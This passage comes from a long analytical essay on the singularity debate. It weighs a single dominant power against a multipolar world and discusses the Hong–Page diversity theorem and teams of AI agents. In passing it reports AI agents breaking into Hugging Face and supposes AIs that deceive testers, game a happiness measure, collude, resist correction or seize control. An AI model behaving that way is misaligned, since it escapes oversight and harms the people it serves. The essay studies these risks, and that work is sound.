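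Their model also allows for an acceleration that soon ends. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. Overall efficiency then only doubles, because the other still costs as much as before. AI might also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as tuning algorithms, and slowly at most others. Such uneven progress would give accelerationists few of the medical and economic benefits they want, but it might still be dangerous, because a hacker can easily check whether an attack has worked.

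Other researchers disagree about how much friction will slow AI progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more AI agents will bring more repetition and waste, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models additional feedback between fields of research and from economic growth. In their simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. This result depends heavily on complete automation, which no company has achieved.

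AI development may be unsafe even when progress isn't visibly speeding up. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices the acceleration. This can also happen across an industry that shares its improvements, even if no single company's feedback is strong enough on its own.

Thorstad's (2022) working paper called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "implausible". The published version calls them "undersupported", which fits the evidence of 2026 better. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems quickly enough to matter for safety.

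Even if Thorstad is right, the choice between speed and caution still makes sense. If an intelligence explosion has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, the lives it might save and the lives it might end both count for a hundredth as much as if it were certain, so the balance between them is unchanged. But a pause would delay ordinary medicines and tools whether or not an explosion was coming, so the less likely an explosion is, the harder a pause is to justify.

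### A trilemma about the word

Singularitarianism is the view that a singularity is likely to come soon and that people should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. According to a philosophical trilemma against this view, "singularity" has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning, and each possibility is bad for singularitarians.

Taken literally, "singularity" has its mathematical meaning of infinite growth. A simple formula for water circling a drain makes the water's speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, which gives an infinite speed at the centre. Real water never moves infinitely fast, and the formula stops applying near the centre. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since then, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

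As a metaphor, "singularity" means a drastic change brought about by accelerating technology. But the early part of an exponential curve looks very much like the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31. After ten they are at 1,024 and 506, and after twenty the first has passed a million while the second is still below 1,000. A forecaster with only the first five years of data could not tell which curve applied.

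If the word "singularity" has no meaning, the claim that a singularity is near cannot be true or false. Defenders of the trilemma conclude that researchers should drop the concept and work on real problems.

The best reply is that a singularity needs neither infinite nor endless growth. An S-curve that levels off far above human ability would be enough to transform the world. The claim is also testable once someone specifies what grows and how fast, as Cunningham and colleagues do. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because, as METR explains, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for fully autonomous growth. Replacing a vague word with a measurable condition is a good response to the trilemma, but the question of value remains, because people can ask, without using the word "singularity", whether to build a machine that might cure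 ageing or kill everyone.

### Judging minds unlike our own

A singularity could leave the world to minds very different from ours. The philosopher David Roden argues in *Posthuman Life* (2014) that such beings might be so strange that nobody could assess their lives before they existed. L. A. Paul makes a related point about individuals in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where she imagines a person who is offered the chance to become a vampire. Every vampire this person knows recommends it, but she cannot know what it would be like for her, and the change might alter the preferences by which she would judge it.

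This objection has two versions. In the first, people lack facts, such as whether the new minds would be conscious. Research might supply those facts, so this version supports waiting, which is a way to manage the singularity and not a reason to reject the debate. In the second, people lack a standard for judging posthuman life. Even with a complete description of it, they could not tell whether it was good, because their values developed for human lives.

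If people cannot call posthuman life good because they lack a standard, they cannot call it bad either. Successionists could not praise the new minds as worthy heirs, and their opponents could not say that the new minds' civilisation would be worse than ours. But people could still judge how that civilisation came about. If it began with the killing of eight billion people, they could condemn the killing without understanding the killers' art or philosophy.

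People also need not be completely ignorant of posthuman values. A medieval monk who saw a modern city might be appalled by its empty churches and baffled by most of its occupations, but he could still recognise that its children rarely die, and he would be right to think this good. Severe pain is probably bad for any being that feels it, however unfamiliar its other experiences. Bernard Williams argued more generally in *The Human Prejudice* that people have no standpoint outside human life from which to rank beings, so judging by human values is not a mistake that a neutral standard could correct.

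These replies save only some judgements, which affects the case for speed. In Bostrom's simplest model, which compares 40 more years of life with 1,400, the break-even risk is 97 per cent. Suppose people could compare only the first 100 of the 1,400 years with life today, because their minds would change too much after that. If they counted only those 100 years, the break-even risk would fall to 60 per cent.

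### Many technologies instead of one track

Yuk Hui rejects the assumption, shared by accelerationists and many of their opponents, that every society is travelling along the same technological path. The political scientist Henry Farrell, on his blog Programmable Mutter, traces both sides of Silicon Valley's main dispute about AI to Vinge's essay. One side expects uncontrollable AI to crush civilisation and the other expects AI-enhanced humanity to spread through the cosmos, a choice that Farrell calls "Vinge's Fork". Hui would object that both sides take for granted the technological path leading to that choice.

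In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), Hui uses "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture joins its technical activities to its moral order and its picture of the cosmos. He discusses an old Chinese story about a butcher whose knife stays sharp for nineteen years because he follows the gaps in the ox instead of hacking at it. The butcher's skill is inseparable from an understanding of how to live. After China's defeats in the Opium Wars, reformers hoped to adopt Western technology only as a tool and keep Chinese thought intact. Hui thinks they failed because technology is not neutral, and Western technology brought Western ways of thinking with it.

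Hui calls for "technodiversity", in which different cultures develop modern technology for different ends and on different principles. A local-language version of the same chatbot would not be enough for this. He does not want to restore ancient crafts or reject modern science. Tang and Weyl's Plurality also values differences between people, but Hui is more concerned with different ideas of technology itself.

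His argument shows that faster and slower are not the only choices. But the Opium Wars also suggest the best reply to him, because Chinese reformers adopted foreign weapons after losing to countries that had them. A society that chooses a gentler technology may not be able to keep it if a rival builds superintelligence, and more variety could even make such a rival more likely. If twenty societies choose independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of building superintelligence, the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent. To protect technodiversity from that danger, the societies would have to agree on what none of them may build, which is a form of management.

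### Whose interests the debate serves

Political critics ask who benefits when people talk about superintelligence. In *The Singularity Cult*, John Horgan observes that some of the world's richest men now believe in some version of the singularity. They have grown close to President Trump, who has encouraged AI investment and cut regulation. Horgan recommends Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, a critique of Silicon Valley's plans for AI and space. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" for a group of beliefs popular in the industry, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism.

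The critics argue that both hopes and fears about AI can serve AI companies. A promise to end disease attracts investors, and a warning that AI might end the world makes the product sound powerful. Either can draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Torres and Gebru also argue that a system meant to do everything is hard to test because, unlike one built for a definite task, it has no clear specification.

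Self-interest is a good reason to check a claim but not to reject it. A drug company profits from warning about a disease, but the disease may still be real. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label "TESCREAL" tells us anything, and the label does cover people who disagree sharply, including accelerationists and those who want AI development to stop. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in Anthropic's account of self-improvement "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Both could be true, so measurements by outsiders are valuable.

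There is also some evidence against the charge of distraction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments in which reading about AI catastrophes did not make people less worried about present harms. But the experiments measured ordinary readers' opinions, and the critics are at least as concerned about where money and political influence go.

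### If an intelligence explosion began

If an intelligence explosion began, that would refute the claim that self-improvement is too weak to cause one. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits would still matter, because those constraints would help determine how far the explosion went. The trilemma would lose most of its interest, because people would have an event to point to and urgent decisions to make about it, even though growth would still never become infinite.

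Posthuman lives would become harder to judge as the new minds grew less like ours. Hui's hope for many technological paths might fail if one system came to dominate, though that would not show that the single path was better. If superintelligence arrived, political critics could no longer suggest that it was only a sales pitch, but their questions about ownership would matter more. In *Lo-fi & Pinkscale*, Ryan Madson predicts that a singularity would amplify existing inequality and oppression. If a few companies owned the machines that did nearly all the work, other people would have little to bargain with, whether the intelligence explosion had come quickly or slowly.

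## The case for a single dominant agent

If several powers survive a singularity, they will probably go on competing. Defenders of a singleton, a single decision-making order at the top, think this competition would gradually destroy most of what people value, even if nobody started a war and every power began with good intentions. They favor a singleton because no rival could force it to give up art, leisure or kindness to keep up.

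### Why the fastest growers inherit everything

Imagine two lineages of software minds that start out equal in size. The busy lineage puts all its effort into growth and expands by 3 per cent a year. The leisured lineage spends one of those three points on art, play and friendship, so it expands by 2 per cent. If growth compounds continuously, after 1,000 years the busy lineage is larger by a factor of

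e^((0.03 − 0.02) × 1,000) = e^10,

or about 22,000.

At that stage the leisured lineage need not have lost anything, since it would be 485 million times its original size. But if both lineages need the same limited supply of energy and matter, and each gets a share in proportion to its size, the leisured lineage's share drops from half to about one part in 22,000. Its members could avoid this by giving up their leisure, but then leisure would disappear anyway, and art could disappear the same way even if nobody disliked it.

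The argument assumes that descendants inherit the taste for leisure and that leisure slows growth, which is disputed. A large gap also takes time to develop. If art reduced annual growth by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the busy lineage would be only 2.7 times as large as the other after 1,000 years, and would need 10,000 years to become 22,000 times as large.

Bostrom applied this reasoning to the far future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He contrasted "eudaemonic" agents, which enjoy the kinds of activity people value, with agents that do only what helps them spread. Humour, dancing and conversation may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, partly because they are hard-to-fake signs of a healthy mind, but they might not help software spread. In one of his scenarios, uploaded people hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient standard modules until nobody conscious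 remains, though the economy could keep growing. Bostrom concluded that if evolution is leading to a bad outcome, only a singleton could change its course.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made the argument famous by naming uncoordinated competition after Moloch, an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. In philosopher Joe Carlsmith's summary, from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, winning a competition brings power, so anyone who sacrifices something good for more power becomes more likely to win. Alexander's solution is a "Gardener over the entire universe" who would pursue human values and whom no rival could outcompete.

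### The race to the stars

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what such competition might do to space. In his model, colonies at "oases" such as stars send out ships, called "seeds", to start new colonies. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it, because property rights would be hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

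Suppose a colony can build 1,000 ships and one in 500 survives the journey. The colony then founds two new ones on average. Colonists who left sooner, with only 500 ships, would found just one, but they would reach the next star earlier. If their descendants do the same, they pull ahead and take the best stars. Other colonists might use the surplus to build faster ships and accept more losses. At the frontier, this continues until there is no surplus left to trade for speed. In Hanson's notation, the colonists who stay in front are those who maximise

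x/T, subject to G ≥ 1,

where x is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, T is the time between them, and G is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. At the best strategy G is typically exactly 1, so enormous growth at each star only makes up for enormous losses between stars.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel, leaves charcoal and ash, and passes by whatever burns too slowly. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they use what they have to chase the frontier instead of settling down to build lasting civilisations.

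The model assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies decide for themselves, and that the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to win. *Space races* questions how much time selection would have. Hanson's ships make short hops, so there are many generations, but colonists who travelled very long distances in one journey would need only a few. A strategy that leaves 10 per cent more descendants in each generation has only about a third more after three generations, but overwhelmingly more after 100. Long journeys would therefore weaken the case for a singleton in deep space, but not at home, where software minds might copy themselves every few minutes.

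### What one power could do

Singletons can be good, bad or neutral, as Bostrom says. A good one is attractive because it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve.

War is the clearest example. Two equally strong states that each spend 20 per cent of their income on weapons would be about as evenly matched if each spent 2 per cent, but neither dares to cut spending alone. A treaty may help if each can inspect the other. Under a singleton there would be no rival army to fear, and both populations could spend the other 18 per cent on something else.

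A singleton could also protect a commons, a resource that everyone can use and nobody owns. Suppose 100 fishing fleets share an ocean, and each extra tonne of fish caught today reduces later catches by five tonnes, spread evenly among the fleets. A fleet that takes an extra tonne loses only a twentieth of a tonne later, so all 100 fleets take more. An authority over the whole ocean could charge each fleet for the full five tonnes, and then none would take the extra fish.

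Unclaimed stars are a commons too, but harder to police. If a colony 100 light years away breaks the rules, the authorities on Earth cannot know for a century, and their ships would take more than another century to arrive. A singleton would therefore have to fix the colonists' aims, or send reliable enforcers with them, before the first ships left. Hanson (2008) wrote that whether our descendants exploit their surroundings ruthlessly or gently depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

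Limits on dangerous technology have to cover everyone who could build it, since one holdout may be enough to cause a disaster. Yudkowsky has argued that saving humanity requires someone to use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only to show roughly how much power is needed. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do. It would be hard to build a singleton that could enforce this ban everywhere but was too weak to enforce anything else.

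None of these examples proves Alexander's claim that a singleton is the *only* solution. States have managed some shared problems by treaty, including damage to the ozone layer. Carlsmith points out that the answer depends on facts nobody yet knows, such as how much of a disadvantage goodness is in a competition, and how well superintelligent rivals would coordinate without a ruler. If they could easily make binding agreements, they might get most of the benefits of a singleton without having one. A defender of the singleton has to identify a danger that such agreements would not prevent. Slow selection is probably the best candidate, because it works through many small choices, none of which looks like a breach of the peace on its own.

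### A peacekeeper among many communities

A singleton could also resemble Bostrom's almost undetectable machine, which guarantees security and otherwise lets people live as they like. The philosopher Robert Nozick described something close to this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed people as different as Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and Gandhi, and doubted that any one kind of society could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people may found, join and leave communities of many kinds, but may not force their ideal on anyone else. A community can be strict, and can even ban private property, as long as its members are free to leave. A central authority stops communities from attacking one another, settles their disputes and protects the right to leave.

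Nozick also defended the framework on practical grounds. People know too little to design the best society in advance, so he preferred a process in which they try many designs and leave the bad ones. This framework is probably the most attractive form of singleton, since it ends war without giving up variety.

But the busy lineage could become 22,000 times as large without an army, so the peacekeeper would have to limit growth as well as keep the peace. While the two lineages are equal in size, it could tax the busy one at half a per cent of its wealth each year and give the money to the leisured one, so that both grew at 2.5 per cent. Nozick would have objected strongly, since he thought taxing people's earnings was on a par with forced labour. The peacekeeper could instead give each of 100 communities a permanent 1 per cent of all energy and matter. No community could then crowd out another,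 but the rule would work only if nobody could sell their share or lose it in a bet.

The right to leave also protects people less when minds can be designed. A community could create members who never want to leave, however badly it treats them, so their staying would not show that they are treated well. To prevent this, the peacekeeper would have to decide which minds are acceptable to create. A defender of this kind of singleton has to explain how it could make such decisions, and control growth, without gradually becoming the gardener it was meant to replace.

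### Mistakes that nobody outside could correct

A country that governs itself badly can learn from its neighbours, lose people to them or, in the worst case, lose a war to them. A singleton has no neighbours, so if its values contain a mistake, it has to correct the mistake itself, and it may see no need to.

The problem is worse if the singleton is a superintelligent AI. The Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* notes that the AI's designers would have to get its values right the first time, because they could not shut it down and try again. They would also have to expect any measure of value to go wrong when something powerful pursues it. For example, an AI that aimed to raise people's reported happiness might find it easier to change the reports. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it even when it could refuse. A singleton's defenders need to show that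 it would stay corrigible, or that courts, elections or other internal checks would still bind it when no outsider could help enforce them.

Lock-in makes mistakes permanent. A world government founded in 1700 would probably have permitted slavery, and if no one could challenge it, it might still permit slavery today. Every earlier generation made serious moral errors, and people today probably do too. A singleton could reduce this danger by fixing only a few rules, such as a ban on torture, and leaving everything else open to change, but it would still need to be sure those rules were right.

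The confidence a founder would need in a singleton depends on the alternative. Suppose a good singleton would produce a future worth 100, a bad one −100, and a world of many powers 60. The singleton is then the better bet only if its chance of turning out well is above 80 per cent. If competition would reduce the value of the many-power world to 5, the required chance falls to about 53 per cent. The case for a singleton therefore depends heavily on the selection argument, and someone who thinks competition is fairly harmless has little reason to take the risk.

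Delay also has some value here, because a world of many powers could still form a singleton later, whereas a singleton might never allow a return to many powers. Waiting would do little harm unless the fastest-growing powers were about to become too strong to control, so anyone who wants a singleton early has to show that the opportunity will not last. Founders could also set a date on which the singleton must dissolve itself, but nobody could force it to keep that promise.

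### The risk of tyranny

Alexander admits that with complete coordination from above "you risk Stalin", while complete freedom from authority leaves people stuck in every trap that competition creates. He calls the choice a really hard problem. Carlsmith observes that by the end of the essay Alexander seems to have chosen coordination and to be ready to run a substantial risk of a Stalin.

Carlsmith shares many of Alexander's and Yudkowsky's worries, but he is uneasy about an inconsistency in how people talk about power. People who fear an AI that would take over the universe for its own purposes describe its desire for control as part of what makes it bad. A group that built a singleton to carry out its own values would have the same desire, and would differ from the AI only in how it wanted to use that control. Its members may find this difference decisive, but everyone else would have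 to trust their stated intentions, and many of history's worst rulers also said that they meant well.

A defender of a single dominant agent can answer that central planners often failed because they lacked information and the means to use it. A superintelligence might have both, and Carlsmith says some people already talk about planned economies as workable again. Better information would prevent many accidental disasters, but it would not make a ruler care about the people being ruled, and it would make a cruel ruler more effective.

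How a singleton begins matters a great deal. A world republic that billions of people had agreed to join and an AI that one company had used to seize control would both be singletons, but people would have much reason to trust only the republic. Agreement may also be easier to reach than it sounds. Carlsmith notes that agents have less reason to fight for total control if extra resources soon lose their value to them. For example, if a group values resources by their square root, with all resources counted as 1, a guaranteed tenth is worth √0.1, or about 0.32, while a one-in-ten chance of winning everything is worth only 0.1. Ten such groups, equally likely to win, would all prefer a secure tenth under a common authority to a fight for the whole. The bargain would fail if some of them valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last, or did not believe the guarantee.

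### Whether a singleton would fall apart

*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in Palladium, claims that a lasting singleton is impossible, not merely dangerous. It argues that a successful value system changes the world in ways that make the system's own assumptions obsolete. Its example is liberty in America, which it considers a much less clear ideal now than in the eighteenth century. A ruler that made progress very fast would face the same problem sooner.

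The essay also predicts that a singleton would split into factions. It would need separate parts for separate jobs, as governments need armies, spy agencies and industries, and each part would want more resources. It could settle some disagreements, such as whether to build with heavy industry or with self-replicating nanotechnology, only by trying both on a large scale, and each attempt would create a group with an interest in continuing it. States usually hold such groups together by uniting them against an outside enemy. A singleton that had conquered the world would have none, so its parts would turn on one another.

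These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could rule forever by winning once, but they are weaker as proof that it is impossible, because the evidence comes almost entirely from human minds and institutions. Unlike people, software can copy its values exactly. If three copies of a set of instructions each independently have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being damaged, and the system always follows the majority, the chance that damaged copies form a majority is about three in a million. This protects against accidental damage, but not against a ruler that reinterprets the instructions after long thought.

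Palladium also draws on mathematics. Results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem and the halting problem limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute failed in a long search for AI designs that provably keep their values. But a system can be reliable without being able to prove that it is. Löb's theorem can even help agents cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, uses it to construct simple programs that read each other's code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will. The game is very simple, so the result falls far short of showing that agents could hold an empire together, but it is evidence against the idea that the theorems rule such cooperation out.

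If the Palladium essay is right, a singleton could not provide permanent safety, but lock-in would also be less of a danger. The essay instead predicts an endless struggle among new kinds of life, and argues that AGI, if it works, will cause human extinction. A singleton that lasted only a few centuries might still be worth having, but its defenders have to show that it would last long enough to carry humanity through the most dangerous period, and that its collapse would not start the war it was built to prevent.

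### Exploration without rivals

Independent agents try different things, and they know their own circumstances better than any distant centre. Most new companies fail, but a few find something that established ones had dismissed. A singleton that solved every coordination problem could still stagnate if it could not produce such variety within itself.

A single dominant agent could easily produce some kinds of variety. The random variation that drives biological evolution is simple to simulate. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, an AI that reached the highest league of human players in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, by having many versions with different strategies compete within one training programme that had one overall goal. Central control can also save effort. If ten rivals secretly test the same 1,000 ideas, they run 10,000 tests, while a single organisation could run 1,000 and record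 which ideas failed.

A single agent can vary its behaviour more easily than its judgement. Suppose a valuable idea looks poor enough that only one competent judge in ten would fund it. With ten independent judges, the chance that at least one funds it is 65 per cent. Ten copies of the same judge would all decide alike, so the chance stays at 10 per cent. A singleton that judged every idea in the same way could run millions of experiments and still never run the one it needed.

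A singleton that understood this could fund some rejected ideas at random. Giving each rejected idea a 5 per cent chance would raise the odds for the valuable idea in this example from 10 to 14.5 per cent, but it would also fund many bad ideas. It would do better to maintain groups of judges with really different standards and let them spend resources on projects the centre thought foolish. Large companies find this difficult today, partly because an internal venture may threaten the main business, which gives managers a reason to close it and its founders a reason to leave.

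A singleton might not have these conflicts if all its parts shared final aims. But such parts may also share blind spots, and parts independent enough to avoid those blind spots might one day refuse to rejoin the whole. To answer this objection, a defender of the singleton would have to describe an arrangement in which the parts can disagree with the centre long enough to prove it wrong but cannot become its rivals.

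## The case for many independent agents

A multipolar world has no centre, so nobody has to design a way for the parts to disagree with it. Defenders think this independence protects people from tyrants, exposes mistakes and speeds up discovery. These are instrumental arguments, so they would fail if a single power could do the same things just as well. Some of these arguments require many powers, while others require only many kinds of mind.

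### One good ruler or many powers

People who hope to make superintelligence safe tend to imagine one of two worlds. In one, trustworthy developers build a single superintelligent AI before anyone else does, and build it so well that nobody needs protection from it. In the other, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and people are safe because no one can overpower all the rest.

Defenders of a world with many independent agents appeal to history. Some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century, such as Stalin's terror and the famine under Mao, happened under rulers whom nobody at home could stop. Runaway AI, by contrast, is mostly hypothetical, so they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to concentrate power. But a world of many powers also produced two world wars, and no world government has ever existed to compare it with. The danger from AI also looks less hypothetical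 since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although that was far short of a takeover.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, lists dangers that a single AI project would create even before it succeeded. Rivals with nuclear weapons might attack if they believed the project was about to give its owner control of the world. Spies and criminals would have a single target. Inside the project, people would compete for control of it, and the most ruthless would have an advantage. A single organisation would also test its AI less thoroughly than a whole industry could, so a deceptive system could more easily escape notice.

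The post acknowledges that having many powers brings its own dangers, including the spread of biological weapons, repeated takeover attempts and the traps that competition creates. It suggests that personal AI agents could make it easier for people to find partners, negotiate deals and enforce them, so that groups could escape some of those traps without a ruler. It also suggests that engineers could build software from isolated parts, each with only the access it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into one part gains little. The post concludes only that multipolar futures deserve more attention. The Foresight Institute funds work on them.

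### More holders, more chances of disaster

Every extra holder of a dangerous technology is another possible source of disaster. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a global catastrophe, the yearly risk is almost 10 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with a hundred.

Whether several independent agents are safer than one depends on whether the rest can contain those that fail. Imagine five equally powerful AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of turning against people. The chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. If one is enough to destroy the world, five AIs are about four times as dangerous as one. But if the loyal AIs can win whenever they are in the majority, disaster requires at least three to turn, and the chance of that is below 1 per cent.

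Dispersing power is a much better defence against takeovers than against weapons that any owner could use to kill everyone, because an AI that tries to seize power has to defeat its rivals, while a single culprit can release an engineered pandemic. The defensive technologies that d/acc supporters favour could make it possible to contain some of those weapons. For the rest, even a multipolar world would need limits that every power accepted.

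The calculation also assumes that the AIs fail independently. If all five are copies of one model with the same hidden fault, they may all fail together, even if each has a different owner, and the chance of disaster goes back to 10 per cent.

One reader of *Multipolar AI is Underrated* pointed out that having several advanced AIs makes it more likely that at least one is trustworthy, but also that at least one is dangerous. People too weak to control any of them might still decide a conflict between two evenly matched AIs by helping the better one. The reader also thought people could trust a debate between AIs more if their designs were unrelated, because such AIs would be less likely to collude. Helping the better side in a conflict would be decisive only if the contest were close and people could tell which side was better.

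### What the Hong–Page theorem proves

Other defenders of plurality argue that varied groups find better answers. Hong and Page summed up the best-known result, from their 2004 paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, as "diversity trumps ability".

Their simulation places 2,000 possible solutions on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver has three step lengths, chosen from 1 to 12, and tries them in turn. It moves whenever a step leads to a higher value and stops when none of its three steps does. In a group, each member starts where the previous one got stuck. The ten solvers with the best individual scores reached an average value of 92.6, while ten picked at random reached 94.5. The best solvers had similar step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

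Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain this result. It makes four main assumptions:

- no solver ever moves to a worse solution
- every solver fails to find the best solution from at least one starting point
- wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it
- one type of solver has a higher average score than any other

A small example meets all four conditions. A problem has three solutions, worth 0, 90 and 100. Ann can get from 0 to 90 but no further. Ben can get from 90 to 100 but cannot move from 0. If each solution is equally likely to be the starting point, Ann scores 93.3 on average and Ben scores 66.7. Two copies of Ann still score 93.3, but Ann and Ben together always reach 100.

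The theorem extends this to large groups drawn at random from a fixed set of types, with any number of copies allowed. With probability 1, there are group sizes for which a random group beats an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger draw. A large enough random group will almost certainly contain every type, and a group with every type always finds the best solution. The best performers in a much bigger draw will all be copies of the single best type, which sometimes fails to find it. The theorem therefore proves that a group containing every type beats a group of copies of the best type, but it does not cover groups of different experts.

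The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called the theorem wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The error concerns ties, where a solver can move between two equally good solutions without improving anything. To show how odd the corrected result is, Thompson imagined six types of solver. Fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six types, while the best 50 of 10,000 picks will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best type. Hiring doesn't work this way, because applicants are not copies of one another. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) removes the copies and, using assumptions it describes as more realistic, derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

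Clones are much less far-fetched in AI, where a company can choose between 50 copies of its best model and a mixture of models. But the theorem underestimates what a team of copies can do, because it assumes that 50 copies achieve no more than one. Copies of an AI model can divide up a task, and the randomness in how language models choose their words lets them try different approaches.

### When expertise wins

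Thompson also argued that the random groups in the simulation succeeded because they were random, not because they were diverse. Groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than a typical random group. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, replied that the measure was at fault. It treats the step lengths (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same numbers. Groups they built to cover as many different step lengths as possible beat the random ones, so variety did matter in the simulation.

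The same study found that the result depends on the problem. In Hong and Page's version, a solution's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values, so success is mostly luck. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the study, reports a correlation of only 0.16 between a solver's scores on two such problems. Grim and colleagues made the problems smoother by giving random values only to some points and drawing straight lines between them. With random points about two steps apart, the correlation rose to 0.96, so solvers who did well on one problem were likely to do well on the next.

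When the random points were more than about four steps apart, groups of the best solvers narrowly beat random groups. On a scale where 1 is the highest value, groups of the best solvers scored 0.760 at a spacing of six, and random groups scored 0.756. Random groups regained the lead when solvers could choose from more step lengths. At a spacing of eight, they did so when the longest possible step increased from 12 to 24.

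Mixed groups often did best. In one version, all nine members searched at the same time and then continued from the best point any of them had found. In that version, groups with three or four experts did better than groups with more or fewer.

These models are very simple, and *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Hong and Page showed that diversity can beat ability, but not that it usually does. Research on real tasks is mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity tends to matter more when people estimate a quantity, and ability when they solve difficult technical problems.

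### Teams of different AI models

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply these ideas to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They expect scientific breakthroughs to come from varied teams of AI agents, not from one superintelligent agent. They argue that varied teams consider more hypotheses, take longer to settle on a wrong answer, and can have cautious members check facts while bold ones pursue unlikely ideas.

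Their best example is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers concluded that excess acid was to blame. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis, and in the 1980s it turned out to be right. A more uniform profession might have abandoned it.

This example does not depend on the Hong–Page theorem, which the paper overstates. Singer and Garzino Demo write that Hong and Page proved that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems. The 2026 paper cites neither Thompson nor the 2019 study, co-written by Singer, in which experts did better on smoother problems. It also reports no experiments with AI teams, so its case rests on human history and simple models.

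The paper describes three ways to make AI agents differ. Developers can increase the randomness in their output, give them different roles, or build them from different data and designs. The paper warns that a model criticising its own work will usually still have the gaps that caused its mistakes. The same warning should apply to a model given different roles. If its training data left out some chemical reaction, copies told to reason as an economist and as a political theorist will both know nothing about it. Only differences in data or design are likely to fill such gaps.

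Choosing a varied team over the best individuals also loses more ability when individuals differ widely in ability. In a typical run of Hong and Page's simulation, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so the members of a random group were nearly as able as the best solvers. If one AI model were far better than every other, a mixed team might lose much more.

This argument doesn't require many powers, since one company could own the whole team. But a cautious manager might stop unpopular work too early, so Singer and Garzino Demo recommend separate groups of agents with their own resources. A simulation in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) gives this some support. Networks did best in the long run when agents with similar knowledge were close together, because the network stayed more varied.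 Independent powers would provide such separation automatically, although a single organisation could also try to maintain it.

### A society of minds

Some researchers think a superintelligence will be a society from the start. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict that billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents will become more intelligent together, much as a city grows. They think the usual picture of one machine improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

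Their first piece of evidence is that earlier jumps in intelligence were social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the last, and writing made possible institutions that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. Their second piece of evidence comes from current AI. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce what looks like an argument between several points of view when they work on hard problems. Strengthening these internal arguments made the models' answers more accurate, and training that rewarded only accuracy made such arguments more common.

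The evidence from reasoning models shows that argument helps a mind to think, but the argument takes place inside one model, which one company can own, so a singleton could use the same method. The historical evidence may not apply to AI either, because human scribes could not copy themselves as AI agents can. Even if the prediction is right, a society of a trillion agents that all served one owner could still be a singleton.

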